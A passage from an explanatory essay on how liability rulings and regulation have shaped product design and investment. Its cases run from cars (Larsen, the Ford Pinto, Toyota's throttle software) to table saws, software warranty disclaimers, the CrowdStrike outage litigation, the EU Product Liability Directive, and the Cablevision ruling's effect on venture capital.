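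General Motors also argued that the 1966 Act should replace lawsuits as the source of safety standards. The judges pointed to a clause under which a carmaker can be liable even if it complies with a federal standard. The ruling therefore let juries examine features that regulators had not covered and demand more than the regulators' minimum. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, later called *Larsen* the primary authority for the duty to design for collisions. *Approaches to Product Liability Risk in the U.S. Automotive Industry* (Babcock, 1994) reports that by the early 1970s any collision could lead to a claim against the manufacturer.

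*Larsen* made a large change in the law, but its effect is hard to find in any particular part of a car. Cardozo had told carmakers to inspect their wheels, whereas an engineer who read *Larsen* would learn that crashes mattered but not how strong to make a roof.

Many similar accidents can show an engineer more clearly what to fix. In *Automobile Products Liability Litigation*, Philo (1965) describes the 1961 Pontiac Tempest, whose front cross member could catch on railroad tracks and manhole covers. General Motors faced more than 150 lawsuits within two years of introducing the car. Philo writes that the company had to redesign it before the model year ended. Many of the suits may have come after the redesign, so the accident reports alone could have prompted it.

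### The Pinto and the famous memo

In May 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The fuel tank ruptured and the Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. The tank sat behind the rear axle, where a collision could crush it against the bolts of the differential, the gear housing between the rear wheels.

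In February 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced award in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

Many accounts of the case feature a memo in which Ford supposedly decided that it was cheaper to let customers burn than to fix the Pinto. Ford's analysts did write a cost-benefit memo in 1973. They compared the benefits of reducing fuel leaks with the cost of changing the vehicles:

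| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Changes to cars and light trucks | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

Under Judge Hand's formula, a manufacturer could decline to make the change, because it costs almost three times as much as the harm it would prevent. This result depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. With the other figures unchanged, the cost of the change would equal the harm prevented if each death were valued at about $690,000.

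In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the legal scholar Gary Schwartz explained that Ford prepared the memo for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The memo was not about the Pinto's design, and its calculation covered the whole American market and left out rear-end collisions. The $200,000 was NHTSA's estimate of what a death costs society, not Ford's prediction of what it would have to pay victims. The judge in Grimshaw's case excluded the memo, so the jury never saw it.

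Schwartz also doubted that the Pinto was unusually dangerous overall. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), which relies on his research, reports 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos a year, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general and 6.8 for all vehicles. The Pinto did worse on deaths in rear-end collisions with fire, which were the issue in court. Its rate from 1975 to 1980 was 2.74, against 2.24 for comparable cars. Neither figure is a clean measure of the original design, because the comparison group included the Volkswagen Beetle, whose tank was in the front, and the Pinto figure included later cars with improved tanks.

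Other small cars of the period had some of the same weaknesses. When Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide over another Pinto fire, a prosecution witness compared the Pinto's bumper with those of three competitors and concluded that "they were all bad." The jury acquitted Ford in 1980.

Ford had changed new Pintos before the Grimshaw verdict, because a federal standard required 1977 models to withstand a rear impact at 30 miles per hour without serious leaks. In June 1978, four months after the verdict, Ford agreed to recall older cars, and NHTSA estimated that the recall would cover 1.4 million vehicles. Ford fitted a longer filler pipe, a new seal on the gas cap, and a plastic shield to keep the differential bolts from puncturing the tank.

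The verdict may have hastened the recall, but Ford was also under pressure from the press and the regulator, NHTSA. *Mother Jones* magazine had attacked the Pinto in the fall of 1977, NHTSA had investigated the car, and CBS was about to broadcast a *60 Minutes* report. Lawyers preparing cases against Ford contributed to this pressure by giving information to the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, which petitioned NHTSA and supplied the magazine. The Pinto is better evidence that the information lawyers gather can force a recall than that an appeals court ruling can change how an industry designs its cars.

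Manufacturers may also have learned from the case to avoid writing down calculations like the one in the memo. Shortly before the Grimshaw jury began deliberating, California's highest court had encouraged manufacturers to weigh a design's risks against its benefits. Schwartz believed that many companies hesitated to do this because jurors found it unconscionable. They had more reason to hesitate after a jury returned a $4.9 billion verdict against General Motors over another fuel tank in 1999. A judge later cut the award by more than $3 billion.

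### What engineers told the National Academy

In 1994 the National Academy of Engineering published *Product Liability and Innovation*, which includes Morrow's paper on defensive design. Another contributor was François Castaing of Chrysler, an engineer who had trained and started his career in France. Asked whether courts would design the next generation of cars, he said they already did in part. In *The Effects of Product Liability on Automotive Engineering Practice*, he argued that the threat of lawsuits made cars worse because engineers avoided radical ideas and were afraid to criticize their own products.

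He imagined an engineer who proposes, in a memo, antilock brakes that pulse 20 times a second instead of five and cost less. Her employer should welcome the memo, but a lawyer for someone hurt in an older car could present it as proof that the company knew its existing brakes were deficient. If the company then introduced the new brakes quickly, a jury might take the quick change as an admission of fault.

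Castaing also complained that juries were unpredictable. He described a woman who locked herself in a car trunk to commit suicide, changed her mind, and spent nine days inside. He said a jury held the carmaker liable for not providing an inside release, and the verdict survived an appeal. The facts closely match *Daniell v. Ford Motor Co.* (1984), in which a federal judge in New Mexico threw out the woman's claim before trial. If Castaing meant this case, a senior engineer was worried about a verdict that no jury had given. Engineers may respond to what they hear about the courts as much as to actual rulings. Carmakers began putting releases in the trunks of all new cars because a federal rule required it from September 2001.

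Castaing noted that Ford faced more than 1,000 product liability cases in the United States in 1992, while Ford of Europe faced one. Yet the European carmakers Volvo and Mercedes were famous for safety. This weakens the idea that more lawsuits automatically produce safer cars, but both companies also sold cars in the United States, where injured drivers could sue them.

Babcock, a lawyer for General Motors, explained why verdicts are hard for engineers to use in design. Suppose one plaintiff argues that a fuel tank should have been on the left side of the car, another prefers the right, and a third would accept either side but not the rear. All three win, but three more plaintiffs make the same arguments about the same model and lose. No jury gives its reasons, so the engineer still doesn't know where to put the tank. Federal standards filled almost 400 pages and specified in advance what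 a car had to do, and Babcock thought they affected design far more than lawsuits did.

Castaing and Babcock worked for companies that plaintiffs were suing, so they had an interest in making the courts look bad. But research by outsiders supports part of their account. In a chapter of *The Liability Maze* (1991), John Graham studied the Pinto and particular safety improvements in cars. He found little evidence that liability had been necessary for the improvements, because consumer demand, regulation and engineers' sense of professional responsibility pushed in the same direction. When lawsuits mattered, he thought their main effect was often bad publicity, which could hurt sales more than damages hurt profits.

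Polinsky and Shavell (2010) made a more general version of this argument in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*. A company that hurts its customers may lose sales, and regulators often require safe products anyway, so liability may add little for many widely sold products. The argument is weakest where buyers cannot see a danger and no regulator is looking for it. Both were true in 1916, when paint could hide the wood of a wheel and no federal agency set safety standards for cars. That may be why Cardozo's ruling had a clearer effect than the later ones.

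The evidence could also understate the influence of lawsuits. Garber and Adams (1998), who studied carmakers' incentives, pointed out that researchers can document trial verdicts, but settlement terms are often confidential. If a company quietly settles a claim and moves a fuel tank, researchers have little evidence to study.

### A saw that stops when it touches skin

Table saws are a good test of a ruling's influence because the safety device already existed and no regulator required it. In 1999 Stephen Gass invented SawStop, which runs a small electrical signal through the blade. Contact with skin changes the signal and triggers a brake that stops the blade within a few thousandths of a second. An accident that might have severed a finger usually leaves a small cut instead.

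Carlos Osorio badly injured his hand on a Ryobi table saw that had no such brake. He sued the manufacturer, One World Technologies, and a Boston jury awarded him $1.5 million in 2010. One World objected that a light, cheap saw could not reasonably carry the device, and that the verdict would in effect condemn a whole class of saws. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, upheld the verdict in *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011). It held that the jury could weigh the extra cost and weight against the injuries the brake would prevent.

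The ruling penalized a manufacturer for selling a saw without flesh-detecting technology. It identified the missing device as clearly as the tugboat case had identified a radio, but most manufacturers still did not adopt it. One obstacle was SawStop's patents. When Bosch began selling its own flesh-detecting saw in the United States, SawStop accused it of patent infringement and in 2017 won an order that blocked imports of the saw.

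Cost was another obstacle. If a company sold 100,000 saws a year and the brake added $100 to the cost of each, the redesign would cost $10 million a year. Paying damages would cost less unless the company lost about seven cases as large as Osorio's every year. It could also expect to win some cases. In a similar case in Illinois, a jury sided with Ryobi, although an appeals court ordered a new trial in 2013.

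A federal rule would have applied to every manufacturer at once. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) began work on one on October 11, 2011, days after the First Circuit's decision. Gass and his colleagues had petitioned for a rule in 2003, so the decision may not have prompted the agency to act. According to the Federal Register (2025), the Commission proposed in 2017 that a saw should cut no deeper than 3.5 millimeters into a test probe, standing in for a finger, that approached the blade at one meter per second. At that speed, the saw would have about 3.5 thousandths of a second to react.

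The Commission issued a revised proposal for a table saw safety standard on November 1, 2023. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy objected that the agency had not adequately estimated the costs to small businesses (*Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws*, 2024). On August 20, 2025, under new leadership, the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal (Woodworking Network, *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*). Its acting chairman objected to rules that add unnecessary costs, restrict consumer choice or reduce competition (CPSC, *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings*).

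The formal withdrawal took effect on September 29, 2025, nearly 14 years after the rulemaking began. The Commission does not intend to issue a final rule on the proposal, and any future rule would require a new proposal.

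## How did software come to be sold without a promise that it works?

Carlos Osorio could sue over his table saw because American law treats a manufacturer's duty not to injure people as separate from the sales contract. Software bugs usually cause financial losses rather than injuries, and the contract normally decides who pays for those losses. In the 1980s, software companies were already using their contracts to refuse nearly all responsibility. In the 1990s, courts began to enforce those terms even against buyers who had not seen them before paying.

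These rulings changed less than their reputation suggests. The statute on sales already let any seller refuse to promise that a product works, and software companies had been doing so for about ten years before they won their most famous case.

### The default promise and how sellers remove it

When a merchant sells goods in the United States, the law adds a promise about their quality even if neither side mentions one. This promise, called the implied warranty of merchantability, comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute whose sales rules nearly every state has adopted. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Implied Warranty* (2014), requires goods to be "fit for the ordinary purposes for which such goods are used." Open Casebook's *UCC 2-314, -315 and -714 Implied Warranties, Remedy for Breach of Warranty* includes a second implied warranty, which applies when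 the seller knows the buyer's particular purpose and helps choose the product. A seller's specific claim, such as that a program runs on a certain computer, can become an express warranty.

A seller can remove the implied warranties with a disclaimer. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-316* requires a written disclaimer of merchantability to use the word "merchantability" and be conspicuous, which helps explain why software licenses have paragraphs in capital letters. The phrase "as is" usually works too.

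The contract can also limit what the seller pays if the product fails. The most important limit is on consequential damages, which cover losses that follow from the failure, such as a canceled flight or an underpriced bid. Courts enforce such limits unless they are unconscionable, meaning shockingly unfair. Under the Code, courts presume a limit is unfair when a consumer product injures someone, but not when a business loses money.

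A buyer might try to avoid the contract by suing for negligence, but most states leave purely financial loss to contract law. The law firm Miller Nash's *Washington Supreme Court Announces the Death of Contracts* describes Washington's traditional version of this rule as applying "if nothing broke and no one bled." The usual justification is that businesses can bargain in advance over who bears financial losses, or insure against them. The rule has exceptions, and the firm was complaining about a decision that it thought had abolished the rule in construction cases.

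### A license on the box

Step-Saver Data Systems sold doctors' and lawyers' offices computer systems in which several terminals shared one IBM machine. The operating software, Multilink Advanced, came from The Software Link. Step-Saver sold 142 of these systems between November 1986 and March 1987, and customers began complaining almost immediately. At least twelve sued Step-Saver, which then sued The Software Link and the maker of the terminals.

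Step-Saver had ordered the program by telephone, typically 20 copies at a time. The Software Link accepted each order during the call, and nobody mentioned a disclaimer. But every box carried a printed license that disclaimed almost all warranties and treated opening the package as acceptance of its terms.

Writing for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, Judge Wisdom (1991) ruled in *Step-Saver Data Sys., Inc. v. Wyse Tech* that the disclaimer was not part of the contract. Between merchants, a form that arrives after the deal cannot add a term that significantly changes it unless the other side agrees. The Software Link evidently did not consider the terms essential, because it kept selling to Step-Saver after Step-Saver twice refused to sign an agreement with similar disclaimers.

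The Software Link also warned about the effect on its industry, but Wisdom was not persuaded that making software companies stand behind their claims would inevitably destroy it. He suggested the company take its complaint to a legislature, and sent the warranty claims back to the trial court. His ruling left sellers an easy way to avoid warranties, because he distinguished this disclaimer from a conspicuous one that the buyer sees before the contract is made.

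### Terms inside the box

Five years later, the Seventh Circuit's *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996) reached the opposite result in a case that did not involve bugs. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories. It sold the database on disc to the public for about $150 and charged businesses more. The license in the cheaper package prohibited commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy from a shop in Madison, Wisconsin, and his company sold access to the listings online. The trial judge held that the license did not bind him because its terms were not printed on the outside of the box.

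Judge Frank Easterbrook and his colleagues reversed that decision. The box carried a notice that a license was inside, the program would not run until the user accepted the license, and Zeidenberg could have returned the discs for a refund. Easterbrook pointed out that people routinely pay for insurance and airline tickets before they receive the detailed terms.

He also wrote that if terms that arrive after payment did not count, a company selling software over the internet would be making a broad warranty and would owe consequential damages for any shortfall in performance. He thought this would "drive prices through the ceiling" or return commerce to "the horse-and-buggy age." The remark was not needed to decide the case, so it did not bind other courts. But that July, the law firm WilmerHale's *Intellectual Property Law Bulletin* described the ruling as having "tremendous significance"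 for the software and database industry.

### A bid that was $1.95 million too low

In 2000, the Washington Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a serious bug. M.A. Mortenson, a national construction contractor, used a program by Timberline Software to find the cheapest combination of subcontractors. In July 1993 it ordered eight copies of a new version. That December it used the program to prepare a bid for a Seattle hospital, which ENR's *Liability Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In* puts at $70 million. The program displayed the message "Abort: Cannot find alternate" 19 times that day. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the job, and then learned that its price was about $1.95 million lower than intended.

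Timberline knew about a bug before the sale. An internal memo from May 26, 1993, described "two rather obscure problems" that arose only under four conditions, and concluded that they did not appear to be major. Other customers had run into the same bug, and Timberline had sent some of them a newer version. Its lead programmer later acknowledged that following the four steps in the memo could reproduce Mortenson's error message.

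Timberline's license limited its liability to the fee Mortenson had paid. Mortenson said that nobody at its office had seen the license, because the dealer had opened the packages and installed the software. Even so, the majority of the Washington Supreme Court held in *M.A. Mortenson Company, Inc. v. Timberline Software Corporation* that Mortenson had accepted the terms by using the program, since they appeared on the disk pouches and in the manuals.

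The majority also held that the limit was not unconscionable, partly because Mortenson was an experienced business and had bought licensed software from Timberline for years. It reasoned that discovering a defect after the contract does not make an ordinary limit on damages unfair. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the memo, since Timberline knew about the defect before the contract and only Mortenson discovered it afterward. A dissenting judge accused the majority of "blind deference" to software makers' preferred way of doing business, and would have sent the case back to determine whether Mortenson had ever agreed to the license.

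A limit like Timberline's greatly reduces the legal incentive to fix a bug. Suppose a bug will cost one customer in a thousand $1.95 million, and fixing it would cost $200 per customer. The expected loss is $1,950 per customer, so under Judge Hand's formula the developer should fix it. If the license limits damages to a $5,000 fee, the developer's expected liability is only $5 per customer, far less than the cost of the fix, though it might still fix the bug to keep its customers.

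### What the rulings added

Companies were disclaiming warranties before *ProCD*. The Software Link was doing so in 1986, and the evidence in Mortenson's case showed "an unquestioned use of such license agreements throughout the software industry." Easterbrook found only three earlier cases that touched on these licenses, and remarked that businesses seemed less uncertain about them than scholars were.

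The licenses began largely as a way to stop shops from renting out software. According to a footnote in Wisdom's opinion, software companies feared that shops would buy several copies of a program and rent them overnight to customers, who would duplicate them at home. Copyright law let the owner of a copy rent it out, so the companies called each sale a license and prohibited transfers. Congress restricted software rental in 1990, but companies kept the licenses, which by then also protected them from claims over bugs.

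*Step-Saver* didn't stop companies from using disclaimers either. Timberline was shipping its license two years after that ruling. Since the practice continued after a defeat in a federal appeals court, the later victories probably didn't cause it.

The industry's custom influenced the courts. The trial judge in Mortenson's case said he might have ruled differently "if this case had arisen in 1985 rather than 1997." Gibson described a similar feedback in copyright, where courts treat a practice as legitimate because companies have followed it for long enough. Judge Hand had refused to let the tugboat trade set its own standard of care, but contract law explicitly lets judges use a trade's habits to interpret an agreement.

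*ProCD* added certainty, especially about sales to consumers. Easterbrook's court soon extended the reasoning to mail-order computers, a New York appeals court did the same, and the Washington judges followed those decisions. If Zeidenberg had won, software companies could still have shown buyers the disclaimer before they paid, and online sales soon made that easy. Buyers would most likely have clicked through more disclaimers, with little change in how carefully companies tested their software.

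### Ship early, patch later

Critics argue that this system rewards companies for releasing unfinished products. A developer that owes nothing for a bug can let customers find it and then patch it, while a rival that spends another six months testing loses sales. The White House took a similar view in its March 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, which called for legislation to prevent software publishers with market power from fully disclaiming liability by contract. Timberline fits the criticism, since it judged a known bug too obscure to matter and sent a newer version to only some of the customers who had encountered the bug.

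Defenders reply that customers preferred cheap software that improved quickly. Easterbrook argued that terms more favorable to buyers would raise prices, and that competition protects customers better than judges do. If buyers had wanted a real warranty badly enough, some publisher would have made money by charging extra for one. Publishers also couldn't offer perfect software. A founder of The Software Link testified that making a program completely compatible with others was almost impossible. Warranty liability would be even harder on volunteers who give away open-source code, because they have no sales revenue to pay claims.

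The weakness in this defense is that buyers can't judge what they are giving up. Most cannot inspect the code, much as Donald MacPherson could not see the wood under the paint on his Buick's wheel. Only Timberline knew about the bug in its software, so Mortenson could hardly have bargained over it.

The low cost of patching would have encouraged early releases under almost any legal rule. A carmaker that finds a fault in a steering shaft has to bring thousands of cars into workshops, whereas a software company can send every customer a file. The disclaimers probably mattered most for bugs that were expensive to fix and harmed only a few customers, because complaints from so few people would not have lost the company many sales.

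### Toyota's throttle code before a jury

A license offers much less protection when software may have killed someone. In 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Their lawyers blamed the electronic throttle, in which software controls the engine's power. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

*A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) summarizes the case against the code. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Barr, another software expert, had testified for the plaintiffs. They focused on a part of the program known in court as "Task X," which calculated how far to open the throttle and also ran most of the failsafes. If Task X stopped working, the throttle could stay open with most of the failsafes disabled. A watchdog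 timer is supposed to restart a computer when its software stops responding, but Toyota's did not detect when Task X had stopped. Another backup might not work unless the driver fully released the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car.

The experts also criticized how Toyota had written the code. The function that set the throttle angle was 1,300 lines long and had no test plan of its own. Barr's team counted 80,000 violations of MISRA C, a voluntary set of programming rules for cars. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), Barr read out an internal document from October 2007 in which a Toyota programmer called the engine control program "spaghetti-like."

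Toyota had driven its test vehicles about 35 million miles, and Koopman used a simple estimate to explain why that was not enough. The roughly 430,000 Camrys built in one year would run for 157 million hours annually if each were driven an hour a day. If a single type of chip has 0.2 dangerous hardware faults per million hours, those cars will have about 31 such faults a year, some of which the failsafes would catch. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the 35 million test miles come to about 1.2 million hours, in which Toyota could expect about a quarter of one such fault.

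None of this proved that the software caused the crash. NASA engineers examined Toyota's system in 2010 and 2011 and found no "smoking gun," although Koopman objects that they had limited time and information. One participant in *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, a discussion among safety engineers, wrote that the trial evidence showed plausible ways for the software to cause acceleration but no direct link to the accident. The law firm Dykema maintains that drivers pressing the wrong pedal caused the overwhelming majority of unintended acceleration incidents.

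In October 2013 the jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled before the jurors could consider punitive damages, and by the following summer it was settling hundreds of similar cases.

Koopman thought in 2014 that the trial and its aftermath had raised the bar for carmakers, "at least for now." He was less hopeful in *Practical Experience Report* (Koopman, 2018), where he wrote that following software safety standards was still voluntary for cars sold in the United States. He thought that parts of the industry had ignored modern software safety at least until ISO 26262, an international standard for safety-critical electronics in cars, and that adoption was taking time. The standard dates from 2011, before the verdict, but the verdict may have given some carmakers a reason to adopt it.

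The best-documented changes at Toyota also have other explanations. In December 2012, before the trial, Toyota settled a $1.6 billion class action over owners' financial losses, and some recent models received a software update that lets the brake override the throttle. Toyota had put the 2010 Camry's brake override inside Task X. Toyota also said it had made fundamental changes to its safety controls during a four-year criminal investigation. That investigation concerned floor mats and sticky pedals rather than software, and it ended in a $1.2 billion penalty in March 2014.

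Koopman also warned that lawsuits can reward bad engineering. Injured people typically have to find a specific defect, and obtaining and analyzing a carmaker's source code can cost more than $1 million. Messy code makes that search more expensive, so a carmaker with tidy, well-documented software may be easier to sue.

### Delta's canceled flights

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights and, according to Gizmodo, put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, though it saved $50 million on fuel. Delta sued that October. CrowdStrike argued that, under Georgia law, the companies' contract governed such financial losses.

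On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let much of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike continue, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. Ellerbe held that such allegations were enough to claim gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, in a passage quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. The gross negligence claim matters because many courts refuse to let a contract excuse such conduct. Delta can also pursue a claim that CrowdStrike accessed its computers without permission.

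News reports differ on the rest of the ruling. ch-aviation reported that everything except two withdrawn claims could proceed, whereas Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* described a much narrower case, without the claims for product liability and deceptive business practices. The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame the length of the disruption on Delta's outdated systems and its refusal of help.

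The contract may still determine how much Delta can recover. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Delta to lose or to recover a few million dollars at most, 2LT reported. An award of $5 million would cover less than 1 percent of Delta's claimed loss. CrowdStrike also had reasons to improve besides the lawsuit. Within a week of the outage, three months before Delta sued, it promised to release such updates in stages.

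### Europe makes software a product

The European Union has changed the rule by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, number 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It exempts open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity. In the United States, judges are still deciding case by case whether a chatbot counts as a product.

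Liability under the directive is strict. The manufacturer remains responsible after the sale for defects within its control, including those caused by an update or by the lack of one needed to keep the product safe. A company that ships early therefore has a legal reason to keep patching.

The directive also addresses the problem Koopman described. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. Judges can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company with incomprehensible code could no longer rely on the cost of analyzing it to defeat a claim.

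Companies cannot use a contract to exclude this liability. But the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, and data loss suffered by individuals. It excludes property used only for work, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss. It would not let Mortenson recover its $1.95 million or Delta recover the cost of its canceled flights.

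Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law. If a country misses that deadline, people there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. They have to sue under existing national law, and judges must interpret it in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

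## How far do rulings move investment, and in which direction?

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) notes that European business groups opposed the new product liability directive mainly because they expected it to harm innovation. American manufacturers have made the same complaint about their own courts for decades. Economists have tested this claim by comparing venture capital, research spending, patents and new products before and after a change in legal risk.

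The results differ in both direction and size. Investment tended to rise when companies could reduce their legal risk by making safer products, and it fell when companies could avoid the risk only by leaving the market.

### A video recorder that stored thousands of identical copies

The cleanest test of a single ruling's effect on investment comes from copyright law. In March 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that would run on its own computers instead of in customers' homes. When a customer pressed "record" on an ordinary remote control, Cablevision's computers would save the program on a section of hard disk reserved for that customer. Film studios and television networks sued, arguing that Cablevision itself would be copying and performing their programs without a license.

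If 10,000 customers recorded the same cartoon, Cablevision's system would store 10,000 identical copies. A shared copy would have been more efficient, but an older ruling gave the company a reason to avoid it. In 1984 a federal appeals court ruled against a video shop that played films for customers in private booths. The shop played the same tape repeatedly for different people, so the court held that it was performing the films to the public, which requires permission.

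The trial judge, Denny Chin, ruled for the studios in 2007. A three-judge panel of the Second Circuit reversed his decision in *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008). Cablevision's system held every channel in a memory buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds, which the judges thought too short to count as making a copy. They held that the customer, rather than Cablevision, made the copy on the hard disk. They also held that playing it back was not a performance "to the public," because only one subscriber could watch a transmission from that copy.

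The judges warned that companies could not generally avoid copyright liability by giving each subscriber a separate copy. But engineers now had a design that an important appeals court had approved, and some appear to have followed it closely. In August 2011 the digital rights group EFF reported that Amazon and Google were storing a separate file for every song a customer uploaded to their online music lockers, even when many customers uploaded the same one. EFF attributed the wasted storage to fear of liability. Apple had reportedly paid $150 million in license fees, partly to avoid this duplication. The duplication may have been unnecessary, because a trial court had just relied on a different part of copyright law to accept a locker that kept shared copies.

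The start-up Aereo took the idea furthest. It filled a warehouse with thousands of dime-sized antennas so that each customer watching broadcast television online could have one. Its computers saved a separate copy of the program in each customer's folder, even when many were watching the same one, and began streaming it a few seconds later.

Nobody disputed that Aereo had designed this system around the Cablevision ruling. The Second Circuit (2013) refused to stop the service, reasoning that under its earlier decisions "technical architecture matters." Chin, who had since become an appeals judge, dissented. He called the system a "Rube Goldberg-like contrivance" and saw no sound technical reason to use many small antennas instead of one large one (quoted in Steptoe's *Second Circuit Affirms Judge Nathan's Denial of Television Networks' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*).

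In *ABC v. Aereo, Inc* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Aereo because the majority thought it closely resembled the cable companies that Congress had brought under copyright law in 1976, and that the hidden technical differences did not matter. Aereo filed for bankruptcy that November. Schruers complained in *Symposium* that engineers designing new services had learned only "don't look like cable."

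The Cablevision ruling shaped products in unusual detail, down to the number of files on a disk, because it approved a particular design. Most of the rulings on cars only condemned a design. Aereo's failure shows the danger of building a business on the details of one appeals court's reasoning, which the Supreme Court can reject.

### How much money followed the Cablevision ruling

Before 2008, investors had reason to worry about any start-up that stored customers' music or films. Record companies had sued both the file-sharing service Napster and its backers, and the backers settled in 2006 and 2007 for an estimated nine-figure sum.

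*Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) estimates how much the Cablevision ruling increased venture capital, the money that specialist funds put into young companies. It identifies 243 venture-backed companies in cloud computing, which means storing data or running programs on remote computers. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar, unaffected group. The affected group was American cloud companies, and the comparison group was cloud companies in the European Union.

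Venture capital goes through booms and busts, so Lerner and Rafert measured cloud companies' share of all venture investment in information technology. Their main regression implies these average shares:

| | Early 2006 to mid-2008 | Mid-2008 to end of 2010 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.18% | 6.34% | 3.16 |
| European Union | 1.17% | 1.76% | 0.59 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 2.57 |

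The extra 2.57 points amount to about $730 million over the two and a half years after the ruling, or $728 million after allowing for economic growth and the spread of broadband. When Lerner and Rafert measured investment in dollars instead of shares, their estimate rose to as much as $1.3 billion.

Several checks support a link to the ruling. Investment rose significantly in companies that rent out storage and computing, which often hold customers' files, but not in companies that sell ready-made online software. Investment in American internet companies in general did not rise relative to investment in European ones. Within the United States, investment in cloud companies rose more in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the ruling bound the lower courts. After allowing for the wider market, shares in 25 listed companies with cloud businesses rose by more than 1 percent on the day of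 the ruling and the day after.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Average American investment in cloud companies rose from $131.0 million to $184.7 million a quarter, an increase of $537 million over ten quarters. Even the lowest estimate of the effect is larger than this, which implies that cloud investment would have fallen without the ruling. That is plausible, because the financial crisis reduced venture investment generally. But the comparison group, European cloud companies, received only about $7 million a quarter before the ruling, so a few deals could change the result.

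The estimate also assumes that, without the ruling, the American share would have grown by as many percentage points as the European share. If the American share had instead grown by the same proportion, it would have reached about 4.8 percent, and the extra investment would be roughly $440 million. Lerner and Rafert report that they still find an increase when they use logarithms, which compare proportional changes, but they do not publish the figures.

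Some of the measured increase could also reflect American start-ups adopting the word "cloud" sooner than European ones. The search for companies began with business descriptions that contained the word, which was becoming fashionable at the time.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, helped fund the study, along with Harvard Business School and a research network in Toulouse. Aereo was a member of the association, and Schruers, an association vice president, cited the estimate in his article about Aereo's defeat. The association had an interest in a large estimate, though that does not make the estimate wrong.

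Lerner and Rafert acknowledge that they had no data on investment by large corporations, which built much of the cloud, or on how the ruling affected the production of films and music. They therefore cannot say whether the ruling made the country better off.

Lerner and Rafert's results for France and Germany are weaker. The online recording service Wizzgo opened in France in May 2008, and by November a Paris court had ordered it to pay more than €440,000 in damages. They estimate that French cloud companies then received $16 million less over two years than they would have if their share had grown like that of companies elsewhere in the EU. For Germany, where courts began ruling against similar services in 2006, they estimate a shortfall of about $3 million by the end of 2008.

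The data show no venture investment in French or German cloud companies in the years just before the rulings, so investment there could not have fallen. These estimates show only that investment grew in the rest of the EU while staying low in France and Germany. The quick closure of Wizzgo and similar French services is better evidence that the French ruling mattered.

### When the fear of lawsuits increases research

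The Cablevision ruling reduced a legal risk, and investment probably rose as a result. However, studies of injury lawsuits have often found that legal risk increases investment.

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers in the early 1980s, using spending on liability insurance to measure each company's expected lawsuit costs. At the average level in their sample, liability increased research spending relative to the size of the business by 15 percent, so a company that would otherwise have spent $100 million on research would spend $115 million.

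Liability costs increased investment in research when they were low or moderate but reduced it when they were very high. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were trying to avoid claims over their designs.

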